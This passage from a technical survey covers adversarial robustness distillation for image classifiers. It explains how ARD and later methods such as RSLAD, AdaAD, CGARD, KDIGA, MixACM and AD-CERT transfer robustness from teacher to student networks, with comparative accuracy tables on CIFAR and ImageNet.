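Goldblum and colleagues first confirmed that an ordinary teacher does not make its student robust. Students distilled from an ordinary ResNet-18 at a temperature of 30 had 0.0% robust accuracy (accuracy under twenty-step PGD with an L∞ limit of 8/255). They then used adversarially trained teachers but still trained the students only on clean images. In these experiments, the students learned from the teacher's soft labels, without the true labels.

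| Dataset | Teacher | Teacher, clean / robust | Student | Student, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | MobileNetV2 | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% / 40.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% / 38.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained WideResNet | 84.41% / 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% / 5.46% |
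| CIFAR-10 | TRADES WideResNet | 84.92% / 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% / 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarially trained WideResNet | 59.9% / 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% / 1.30% |

With the robust ResNet-18 as its teacher, the MobileNetV2 reached 86% of the teacher's robust accuracy without training on any adversarial examples. This also saves compute, because an engineer needs to train the teacher adversarially only once and can then distill any number of students, each with the same compute as ordinary training.

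The WideResNets passed on much less robustness, even though both were more robust than the ResNet-18. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet was 8 points more accurate than its teacher on clean pictures, which suggests that this teacher's soft labels for the training pictures acted much like ordinary labels. On CIFAR-100, the student gained almost no robustness from its teacher and had poor clean accuracy. Giving the true labels a weight of just 5% raised its clean accuracy to 75.94% but reduced its robust accuracy to 0.02%.

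The true labels had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Goldblum and colleagues used the robust ResNet-18 as the teacher and varied $\alpha$, the weight on the teacher in the distillation loss. The true label had weight $1-\alpha$.

| Weight on the true label (1 − α) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| 1% | 28.36% | 82.93% |
| 5% | 9.65% | 91.58% |
| 10% | 7.96% | 92.34% |
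| 50% | 2.73% | 92.14% |

A weight of 1% on the labels lowered the student's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a weight of 5% lowered it by nearly 30. Temperature had a much smaller effect, with robust accuracy at 35.44% for a temperature of 1 and between 38% and 39% at every setting from 10 to 100.

Data augmentation also helped. Without it, the student's robust accuracy was 32.05%. Random flips and crops together raised it to 38.21%, presumably because the student saw the teacher's response to more pictures. (The paper's caption for this experiment names a WideResNet teacher, but the final figures are identical to those for the ResNet-18.)

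### The objective

ARD keeps the robust teacher but shows the student perturbed pictures. For a student with weights θ, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T^{(t)}(x)\,\big\|\,p_S^{(t)}(x+\delta)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{(t)}(x),y\big)\Big],$$

where the perturbation δ is an attack on the student itself:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{CE}\big(p_S^{(t)}(x+\delta'),y\big).$$

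The first term of the loss compares the student's output on the perturbed picture with the teacher's output on the clean one. The teacher's output is therefore a fixed target, which the student must match for any perturbation within the limit. Adversarial training has the same structure, but its target is the true label. In TRADES, the target is the network's own output on the clean picture, and that output changes throughout training.

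The second term is the ordinary loss on the clean image with its true label. Goldblum and colleagues used α = 1 for most of their experiments, which removes this term. The true label then affects training only through the attack, which uses it to push the student away from the correct answer.

### One training step

For each batch of training pictures, the method works like this:

1. Get the teacher's soft labels for the clean pictures.
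2. Run PGD against the student's current weights to raise its loss on the true labels. Goldblum and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 from a random start, with a limit of 8/255.
3. Pass the perturbed pictures through the student and compute the loss against the teacher's soft labels.
4. Update the student's weights and leave the teacher's unchanged.

Suppose the teacher gives a clean picture of a cat the logits 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "lorry". At the temperature of 30 that Goldblum and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the soft labels are 0.363, 0.329 and 0.308. After the attack, the student's logits are 1, 4 and 0, so it misclassifies the picture as "dog", and its softened probabilities are 0.325, 0.360 and 0.315. These are close to the teacher's, but the factor $t^2$ compensates for the softening. The gradient of the first term with respect to each of the student's logits is $t$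 times the student's probability minus the teacher's, or about −1.14 for "cat", +0.92 for "dog" and +0.21 for "lorry". The update therefore raises the student's score for "cat" on the perturbed picture and lowers the other two scores, with the larger decrease for "dog".

Goldblum and colleagues also tried using the teacher's output on the perturbed picture as the target, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy. In contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that their student recognised sketches better when it matched CLIP's output on the altered picture. The two studies had different goals, and an output that changes with the perturbation is an odd target for a student that should not be affected by it. In another variant, Goldblum and colleagues added a clean distillation term to the loss, which raised clean accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robust accuracy.

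### Comparison with adversarial training

The main comparison is between MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10, again under twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

| Training of the MobileNetV2 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, adversarially trained ResNet-18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |
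| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher, α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| ARD, adversarially trained MobileNetV2 teacher | 81.22% | 47.95% |

With the ResNet-18 teacher, ARD gained 3.3 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training and lost 1 point of clean accuracy. With the WideResNet teacher, it gained 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy. A student distilled from the same WideResNet on clean images reached only 21.69% robust accuracy. With a 5% weight on the true label, ARD produced a network that outperformed the TRADES one on both measures. ARD is evidently much less sensitive to the labels than clean distillation, though its robust accuracy still fell to 41.16% at α = 0.90 and 25.18% at α = 0.70.

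ARD also worked on CIFAR-100, where clean distillation had failed. With an adversarially trained WideResNet as teacher and α = 0.93, the MobileNetV2 reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to the teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% it reached with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about the same as with adversarial training (55.47% against 55.62%).

The student of the ResNet-18 was almost 6 points more robust than its teacher (50.22% against 44.46%). A ResNet-18 student of the same teacher reached 51.21%, so the gain didn't come from the difference in architecture. But the teacher was poorly trained and unusually weak for a ResNet-18. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) reports an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 83.38% clean accuracy and 49% to 51% robust accuracy, depending on the PGD settings. The student was therefore about as robust as a well-trained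 ResNet-18. When the teacher was a MobileNetV2, ARD improved on it by only about 1 point.

ARD takes as long as adversarial training. Goldblum and colleagues also made a faster version based on "free" adversarial training, which uses each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass provides the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the attack needs no extra backward passes. With four repeats per batch and the TRADES WideResNet as teacher, training took about 5 hours instead of 41. The student reached 83.51% clean and 37.07% robust accuracy, compared with 82.63% and 23.13% for free training without a teacher. Distilling the robust ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2 on clean pictures gave a higher robust accuracy, 38.21%, in about the same time, though with lower clean accuracy. This contradicts Goldblum and colleagues' statement that the faster version of ARD was more robust than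 any MobileNetV2 they had distilled on clean pictures.

### What the perturbed pictures add

An appendix to the paper describes ARD with ordinary teachers, which lets readers separate the teacher's effect from that of the perturbations. All four students below are MobileNetV2s with ResNet-18 teachers.

| Teacher | Pictures shown to the student | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
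| Ordinary | Clean | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Robust | Clean | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Ordinary | Perturbed against the student | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust | Perturbed against the student | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Training on perturbed images made the student fairly robust even when the teacher was not. The result with an ordinary teacher is 2.3 points below adversarial training with true labels, so most of the robustness probably comes from the attack on the student. A robust teacher adds 5.6 points. With an ordinary WideResNet as its teacher, the student reached 42.51%, slightly worse than with the ordinary ResNet-18.

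Non-robust features may explain these results. A robust teacher's output depends mainly on robust features, so a student that copied it exactly on every input would use those features too. On clean images, however, non-robust features usually indicate the same class as the visible object. The student can use them to approximate the teacher's output, and its loss increases only slightly where the teacher's exact probabilities don't follow them. In ARD, the attack reverses whichever non-robust features the student currently uses while the target stays the same, so relying on them directly increases the loss.

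This would explain why a small weight on the true labels does so much damage in clean distillation, since the label term rewards any pattern that predicts the class, however fragile. It also fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that adding images perturbed against the robust teacher to clean distillation hardly changed the student's robust accuracy (38.33% against 38.21%). Perturbations computed on a robust teacher probably don't alter most of the fragile patterns the student relies on.

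Goldblum and colleagues did not discuss non-robust features, and their experiments measured the students' accuracy, not which features the students used. They thought a robust teacher probably gives better probability estimates on the kind of images that attacks produce. The WideResNet results are hard to reconcile with either this explanation or one based on non-robust features. A more robust teacher should rely less on non-robust features and give better estimates on perturbed images, yet its student learned less robustness from clean images. Some other property of the teacher's soft labels must also matter.

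### The same method under AutoAttack

Goldblum and colleagues published before AutoAttack existed, when twenty-step PGD was the usual test. They also tried other attacks on the MobileNetV2 distilled from the TRADES WideResNet. Its robust accuracy was 49.98% under 1,000-step PGD and 50.30% under twenty-step PGD with 100 random restarts, compared with 46.51% and 46.79% for the adversarially trained network. The advantage therefore did not come from using a short attack. But all their attacks used gradients, which is risky given what happened to defensive distillation.

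*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, which proposes a competing method, retrained ARD students on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. The teacher was a TRADES WideResNet with the same clean and PGD accuracy as the one Goldblum and colleagues used. The teacher's robust accuracy was 56.61% under PGD and 53.08% under AutoAttack, the same AutoAttack figure Croce and Hein had measured for a published TRADES network.

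| Student | Training | Clean accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial training | 82.48% | 51.74% | 46.32% |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES | 80.57% | 52.36% | 47.17% |
| MobileNetV2 | ARD | 83.20% | 52.87% | 48.34% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 83.38% | 51.11% | 45.83% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.93% | 53.68% | 49.23% |
| ResNet-18 | ARD | 83.93% | 54.20% | 49.19% |

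AutoAttack lowered every student's robust accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. ARD lost no more than the other methods, so its robustness is real, unlike that of defensive distillation. The ARD MobileNetV2 also kept 55.60% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. If ARD had only hidden the gradient, a gradient-free attack would probably have done better than PGD. Croce and Hein found this in one defence, which kept 20.44% accuracy under Square Attack and 39.99% under their improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

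ARD's advantage over adversarial training is smaller than it first appeared, mostly because the new baselines are stronger. Under PGD, the MobileNetV2 gained about 1 point from ARD, compared with 3.5 in the original experiments with a TRADES WideResNet. Under AutoAttack, the gain was 2 points over adversarial training and 1.2 over TRADES. For the ResNet-18, ARD and TRADES were equally robust, but ARD's clean accuracy was 2 points higher. These figures come from the training checkpoint that did best under PGD on the test images, which slightly inflates the results for all the methods, but the methods rank the same at the end of training.

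On CIFAR-100, with a larger WideResNet as teacher, ARD produced students with higher accuracy under AutoAttack than TRADES did, at 25.53% against 24.16% for the MobileNetV2 and 25.65% against 23.94% for the ResNet-18. Both students also had at least 3.6 points more clean accuracy with ARD than with TRADES. The teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.03%, still more than 4 points higher than either student's.

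## Later methods for distilling robustness

ARD trains a student on pictures perturbed against it and uses a robust teacher's soft labels for the clean pictures as targets. Most later methods keep this outline and change one part of it. The parts are easier to see in a general form of the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,w(x)\;D\big(q(x),\,h_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x'$ is the student's input image, usually produced by an attack. $D$ measures the mismatch between the target $q(x)$ and $h_\theta(x')$, the part of the student's response that the method compares with it. The weight $w(x)$ sets how much each image counts. The table shows what the main methods use for these terms.

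| Method | Picture shown to the student | Source of the target | Quantity matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Perturbed to raise the loss on the true label | Teacher's response to the clean picture | Probabilities |
| Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD) | Perturbed to move the student's output away from the teacher's soft labels | Teacher's response to the clean picture | Probabilities |
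| Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD) | Perturbed to make student and teacher disagree | Teacher's response to the same perturbed picture | Probabilities |
| Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation (CGARD) | Perturbed jointly with a second picture for the teacher | Teacher's responses to both perturbed pictures | Probabilities |
| Knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA) | Clean | Teacher's response to the clean picture | Probabilities and pixel gradients |
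| MixACM | A blend of two clean pictures | Teacher's response to the same blend | Probabilities and activations |

### Changing the target

ARD usually leaves the true labels out of the loss but still uses them in the attack. RSLAD, the method proposed in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removes them from the attack too:

$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x')\,\|\,p_T(x)\big).$$

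If the teacher gives a clean picture a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog", ARD's attack always pushes the student away from "cat". RSLAD's attack pushes the student far from the 60–40 split in either direction, so it can also make the student too confident in "cat". RSLAD then trains the student to match the teacher's soft labels on both the perturbed and the clean picture, with five-sixths of the weight on the perturbed one.

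*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compared these objectives on CIFAR-10, using the same seven-layer architecture for teacher and students. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.48%. A student trained with RSLAD reached 42.38%, one trained with ARD's objective at temperature 1 reached 41.64%, and one distilled on clean images alone reached 0.52%. At 2/255, ARD's objective was ahead of RSLAD by 0.3 points. Perturbed images were therefore essential, while the choice between ARD and RSLAD made little difference.

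A robust teacher still makes mistakes, and copying them may harm the student. Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD, 2022) therefore changes the weight $w(x)$ so that the student relies less on the teacher where the teacher is unreliable, and partly on its own predictions instead. The IAD paper reports that teachers become less reliable as distillation goes on. The teacher's parameters stay fixed, so the cause must be the adversarial examples, which the attack recomputes against an increasingly robust student.

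Two other methods train the student on averaged targets. Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD; Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) averages the true label with the teacher's output on the perturbed image. DARD (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead averages the teacher's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. With a ResNet-56 teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with DARD reached 47.75% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.78% for ARD and 46.63% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 23.44%, compared with 21.54% for ARD. Training on clean images as well as perturbed ones raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.56% to 85.88% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.58%. Zou and colleagues did not compare DARD with RSLAD or AdaAD.

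DARD also has its own attack, adapted from one for image segmentation. It gives more weight at first to pictures that the student still classifies correctly, then gradually evens out the weights. The weighting probably matters little for classification, because each picture's loss depends mainly on its own pixels, and the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which stays the same when the loss is multiplied by a positive weight. Any real difference from PGD would therefore have to come mostly from the attack's Dice loss, a measure of overlap borrowed from segmentation.

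### Searching for disagreement

ARD and RSLAD use one fixed target for every picture within the perturbation limit. Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argued that this makes the student too smooth. Even a robust teacher's probabilities vary a little within the limit, and a student that must ignore this variation may lose clean accuracy. Their method, AdaAD, which they presented in 2023, compares the two networks on the same perturbed picture:

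$$x'=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x')\,\|\,p_T(x')\big).$$

One training step works like this:

1. Pass the current version of the picture through both networks and measure how far their probabilities differ.
2. Compute the gradient of this difference with respect to the pixels, going back through both networks.
3. Move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the difference, then pull it back within the limit.
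4. Repeat these steps ten times.
5. Update the student to match the teacher's output on the final picture, leaving the teacher unchanged.

If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.80 on a clean picture and 0.55 on a perturbed version, ARD and RSLAD train the student towards 0.80 on both. AdaAD trains it towards 0.55 on the perturbed version. If the student's probabilities already match the teacher's on that version, AdaAD's attack has to find a different perturbation where they differ.

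Goldblum and colleagues found that using the teacher's output on the perturbed picture as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. But their attack searched for pictures that raised the student's loss on the true label, and such pictures may also mislead the teacher. AdaAD changes both the target and the attack, which searches for perturbations that make the student and teacher disagree. It therefore does not favor perturbations that fool both networks in the same way.

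AdaAD also allows a larger perturbation limit during training. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and tested them all at 8/255. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.06% at the smallest training limit to 52.86% at the best one, slightly above the teacher's 51.79%. With a more robust WideResNet-34-20 teacher, it rose from 51.37% to 54.23%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Training at 32/255 reduced clean accuracy to below 60% and accuracy under AutoAttack to below 40% for all the other methods they tested. Those methods train the student to give the original answer even when a large perturbation has made the picture ambiguous, while AdaAD only trains it to copy the teacher.

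AdaAD can also use IAD's weights, which reduce the influence of unreliable answers. With the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, adding them raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points for both the ResNet-18 and the MobileNetV2. With the less robust teacher, adding them raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered the MobileNetV2's from 47.97% to 46.03%.

### A second picture for the teacher

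AdaAD has to use the teacher's response to a picture chosen for disagreement, even if the teacher responds badly. CGARD, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, adds a target from a picture that suits the teacher better. For each training picture $x$, it searches for a picture $x_S$ for the student and another, $x_T$, for the teacher:

$$\max_{x_S,\,x_T}\ \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(x_S)\,\|\,p_T(x_T)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x_T)\,\|\,p_S(x_S)\big)\Big].$$

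Both pictures must stay within ε of $x$, and the teacher's cross-entropy loss on $x_T$ must be no higher than on $x$. The method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the training picture and add a tiny amount of random noise to each.
2. Pass one copy through the student and the other through the teacher, and measure the difference between their outputs.
3. Move both copies by 2/255 per pixel value to increase this difference, then pull them back within the limit.
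4. Check the teacher's loss on its copy. If it is higher than on the clean picture, replace the copy with the clean picture.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times.
6. Update the student on its own copy. Its target is the teacher's output on the student's copy, with a weight of 0.7, and on the teacher's copy, with a weight of 0.3.

The last step has two KL terms, but their gradients add up to the gradient for a single target, the weighted average of the teacher's two outputs. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.85 on its own copy of the picture and 0.55 on the student's copy, the student's target for "cat" is 0.64. CGARD's target is therefore much like DARD's, except that CGARD uses a picture found by a search in place of the clean original.

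Li and colleagues justified the search with a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change the teacher's answer:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\ \ge\ \frac{-\log\!\big(e^{\mathrm{CE}}-1\big)}{2L}.$$

CE is the teacher's loss on the picture, and $L$ is the limit on how fast any of the teacher's logits can change as the pixels change. For the cat picture with logits of 5, 2 and 0, the loss is about 0.055 and the numerator is about 2.9. A lower loss increases the numerator, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation to change the teacher's answer. This doesn't show that the teacher's probabilities on low-loss pictures are a better target for a student given a different picture.

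Li and colleagues' experiments give the idea some support. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.46% when they used the teacher's outputs on both copies, compared with 51.84% using only its output on its own copy and 51.83% using only its output on the student's copy. Replacing the joint search with one that found the teacher's copy first, then attacked the student with that target fixed, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 51.01% but raised clean accuracy by 1.29 points.

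### Matching gradients and activations

All the methods so far except plain distillation need an attack at every training step. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, tried to avoid this by comparing the pixel gradients that an attacker would use. Their method, KDIGA, adds this term to ordinary distillation on clean pictures:

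$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p_S(x),y)-\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(p_T(x),y)\big\|_2 .$$

A small perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly δ multiplied by the gradient, so if the student and teacher have the same gradient, δ should raise their losses by about the same amount. Shao and colleagues proved that the student is at least as robust as the teacher if its training loss is exactly zero and both networks respond linearly throughout the region where the teacher is robust. Real networks do not meet these conditions. Another bound in the paper does not require them, but it includes a term for how far each network departs from linearity, and this term can be large.

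On CIFAR-10, Shao and colleagues distilled a TRADES WideResNet into a MobileNetV2. KDIGA raised the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at 8/255 from 5.97% to 17.81%, with 93.03% clean accuracy. ARD reached 20.73%, and combining the two methods gave up to 27.50%. But in all these runs they gave the true labels half the weight, which severely handicaps ARD. Goldblum and colleagues had reached about 50% using ARD without the labels. Even so, ARD still did far better than KDIGA at smaller perturbation limits, with 49.49% against 30.16% at 4/255.

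KDIGA was more useful on ImageNet, where ARD failed to converge in the same experiments. Distilling an adversarially trained ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 gave 31.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary ResNet-18, at a perturbation limit of 0.003 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale (less than one level out of 255). At a limit of 0.01, however, the student's accuracy was 3.9%, compared with the teacher's 30.0%. The student's clean accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 68.7% for the ordinary network.

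A student of an ordinary vision transformer also became more robust than its teacher to perturbations of size 0.003, scoring 25.0% against the teacher's 6.0%, so it can't have copied all of that robustness. Matching gradients may smooth a network's response regardless of the teacher, which would protect it against very small perturbations.

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead matches the student's activations to the teacher's, using pictures blended by mixup. A blend might be 70% of one picture and 30% of another, with the labels mixed in the same proportion. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, each responding to a different pattern. MixACM records each channel's strongest activation anywhere in the picture, then scales the resulting list of numbers to length 1 so that only the channels' relative strengths matter. It trains the student to match the teacher's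 list after each block of layers, and also uses soft labels and the mixed true labels.

Awais and colleagues chose this quantity because earlier work had found that adversarial examples activate channels that ordinary images rarely activate, and that adversarial training makes the activations for the two kinds of image more alike. Their experiments support the choice. With a WideResNet-34-10 student on CIFAR-10, the complete method gave 56.65% robust accuracy under PGD. Accuracy fell to 49.53% without the blended images and to 52.29% without the soft labels. The activation term alone gave 48.38%, while soft labels alone gave 0.21%.

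MixACM avoids the extra computation of adversarial training, which the MixACM paper puts at about seven times that of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-16-10 student with 47% as many parameters as its teacher had 89.93% clean accuracy with MixACM, compared with 83.90% after adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack was about the same, at 43.64% with MixACM and 44.51% after adversarial training. But the method failed on very small students. A WideResNet-10-1 with 0.2% of its teacher's parameters had 1.15% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 38.85% after adversarial training. Such a network may have too few channels to reproduce the teacher's pattern of channel activations.

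Some methods that match activations still need an attack. One, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, matches the distributions of the teacher's and student's features. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, matching features on perturbed images gave 37.49% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 5 percentage points lower than RSLAD.

### Results and training cost

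Results from different papers are hard to compare because teachers and training schedules vary. Li and colleagues retrained several methods, including two not covered above, with the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10. Squeeze training (ST) is a form of adversarial training that also uses low-loss images within the perturbation limit. PeerAiD adds a specialised "peer tutor" network to guide the student. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

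| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, trained with ST | 84.75% | 54.33% | 59.40% | 29.19% |
| Adversarial training | 82.50% | 48.04% | 57.52% | 24.68% |
| TRADES | 82.78% | 47.63% | 56.32% | 22.69% |
| ST, no teacher | 83.43% | 50.01% | 55.75% | 26.04% |
| ARD | 83.29% | 50.01% | 58.44% | 26.42% |
| IAD | 82.84% | 50.10% | 57.82% | 26.80% |
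| PeerAiD | 82.63% | 50.25% | 56.76% | 27.97% |
| RSLAD | 82.98% | 51.49% | 56.55% | 28.00% |
| AdaAD | 84.28% | 52.02% | 58.91% | 27.80% |
| CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 56.93% | 28.49% |

The best distillation method improved on ordinary adversarial training by about 4 points under AutoAttack on each dataset. Part of this gain does not require a teacher, since squeeze training alone made the student exactly as robust as ARD did on CIFAR-10.

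The differences between the leading methods are small. CGARD leads AdaAD on CIFAR-10 by 0.44 points, or 44 of the 10,000 test images, while AdaAD's clean accuracy is 1.32 points higher. Li and colleagues did not report variation between runs. The ranking also depends on the student and the dataset. With a MobileNetV2, RSLAD was more robust than AdaAD on both CIFAR-10 (50.28% against 49.95%) and CIFAR-100 (26.94% against 25.55%), and CGARD was the most robust on both (50.86% and 27.66%). With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that AdaAD led RSLAD by 0.5 points, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported a lead of 1.6 or 2.7 points, depending on the teacher.

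The choice of training method matters even less when the attacker does not have the student's weights. When Li and colleagues computed PGD attacks on a separate robust WideResNet and applied them to the ResNet-18, its accuracy ranged only from 65.21% with adversarial training to 66.94% with CGARD.

The methods differ much more in how much computation they need. ARD and RSLAD need the teacher's output only on the clean picture, so the ten attack steps run through the small student alone. AdaAD and CGARD also run every attack step forwards and backwards through the teacher. A WideResNet-34-10 teacher uses about twelve times as many operations per picture as a ResNet-18 student. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward one, an AdaAD training step needs roughly eight times as much arithmetic as an ARD step, and CGARD needs at least as much as AdaAD. RSLAD gains 1.5 points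 over ARD on CIFAR-10 with little extra computation, while AdaAD gains only another half point with several times the computation. The extra computation is needed only during training, so it may still be worthwhile for a network that will run on millions of phones.

Much of the gain in robustness may not require a large teacher. Huang and colleagues also used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher for another ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training gave 47.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Distillation from the ResNet-18 raised this to 49.06% with RSLAD and 49.61% with AdaAD. With a WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, RSLAD's student fell to 48.45% and AdaAD's rose to 50.06%. The larger teacher also raised the clean accuracy of AdaAD's student from 83.13% to 86.75%. These results suggest that smoother targets and a better choice of perturbed images account for much of the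 improvement in robustness.

### Certified robustness

AutoAttack can find perturbations that fool a network, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Certified robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within ε changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier finds such a proof. This share can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, because no such proof exists for a picture on which an attack succeeds.

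A simple way to find a proof is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every pixel value with the range an attacker could reach and carries these ranges through the network. If a neuron computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible final score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the pixel ranges can change the answer. But IBP treats neurons as independent even when they depend on the same pixels, so the ranges usually become much too wide, which makes ordinary robust networks hard to certify.

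Melis and colleagues developed a training method, AD-CERT, that combines distillation with IBP:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x)\,\|\,p_S(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}} .$$

The first term is ARD's distillation term at temperature 1, with a PGD attack on the student. The second, the IBP term, is the cross-entropy loss for the worst scores that the ranges allow, which trains the network to keep the ranges narrow. The teacher affects only the first term. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two terms have equal weight, but at 2/255 the IBP term has a weight of 0.01.

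The table compares AD-CERT with two earlier methods. MTL-IBP uses true labels instead of a teacher, and CC-DIST matches a teacher's internal features. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and limit | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 81.55% / 64.60% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
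| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97% / 27.73% | 43.78% / 27.88% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

Of the three methods, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in each row, but its lead over CC-DIST is at most half a percentage point, and CC-DIST has higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy, much higher than all three.

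Melis and colleagues retrained CC-DIST with their own teacher and settings, and its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT. They acknowledged that further tuning might narrow this gap, and CC-DIST's published result of 64.60% supports that. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP, which trains without a teacher, averaged 35.05%, so the advantage of using a teacher is probably real but small.

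The robust teacher contributes only part of the improvement in certified accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.85% with the robust teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one. Using the robust teacher's output on the perturbed image as the target lowered certified accuracy to 35.03%.

Certification still lowers accuracy and requires a lot of computation. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and the certified student 53.69%, though their accuracy under AutoAttack differed by only about 5 points. The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. For the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255, training took about seven hours and certification about three days. Melis and colleagues used the same architecture for teacher and student throughout, so they did not test whether AD-CERT can also make a certifiable network smaller.

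## Adding an ordinary teacher to win back accuracy

Most of the robust ResNet-18s in the last section are about ten points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than an ordinary ResNet-18. One explanation is that robust training makes a network lose useful non-robust features. A second teacher, trained only on clean images, might restore some of them.

The problem with this plan is that a student should lose robust accuracy if it relies on features an attacker can reverse within the limit ε. Restoring non-robust features should therefore move the student along the trade-off between the two accuracies rather than improve both.

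### Matching an ordinary network's activations

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, set out explicitly to preserve "non-robust but predictive features". "Vanilla" is their word for a network trained on clean images only. Their method adds a term to an existing form of adversarial training:

$$\lambda\Big(\big\|F_S^{k}(x)-F_T^{k}(x)\big\|_2+\big\|F_S^{k}(x')-F_T^{k}(x)\big\|_2\Big).$$

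Here $F^k$ is a network's activations at layer $k$, $x$ is the clean picture, and $x'$ is the same picture after an attack on the student. The ordinary teacher receives only $x$, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's activations for $x$ from both $x$ and $x'$. Matching activations at the last of the ResNet-18's four blocks worked better than matching earlier blocks or the logits.

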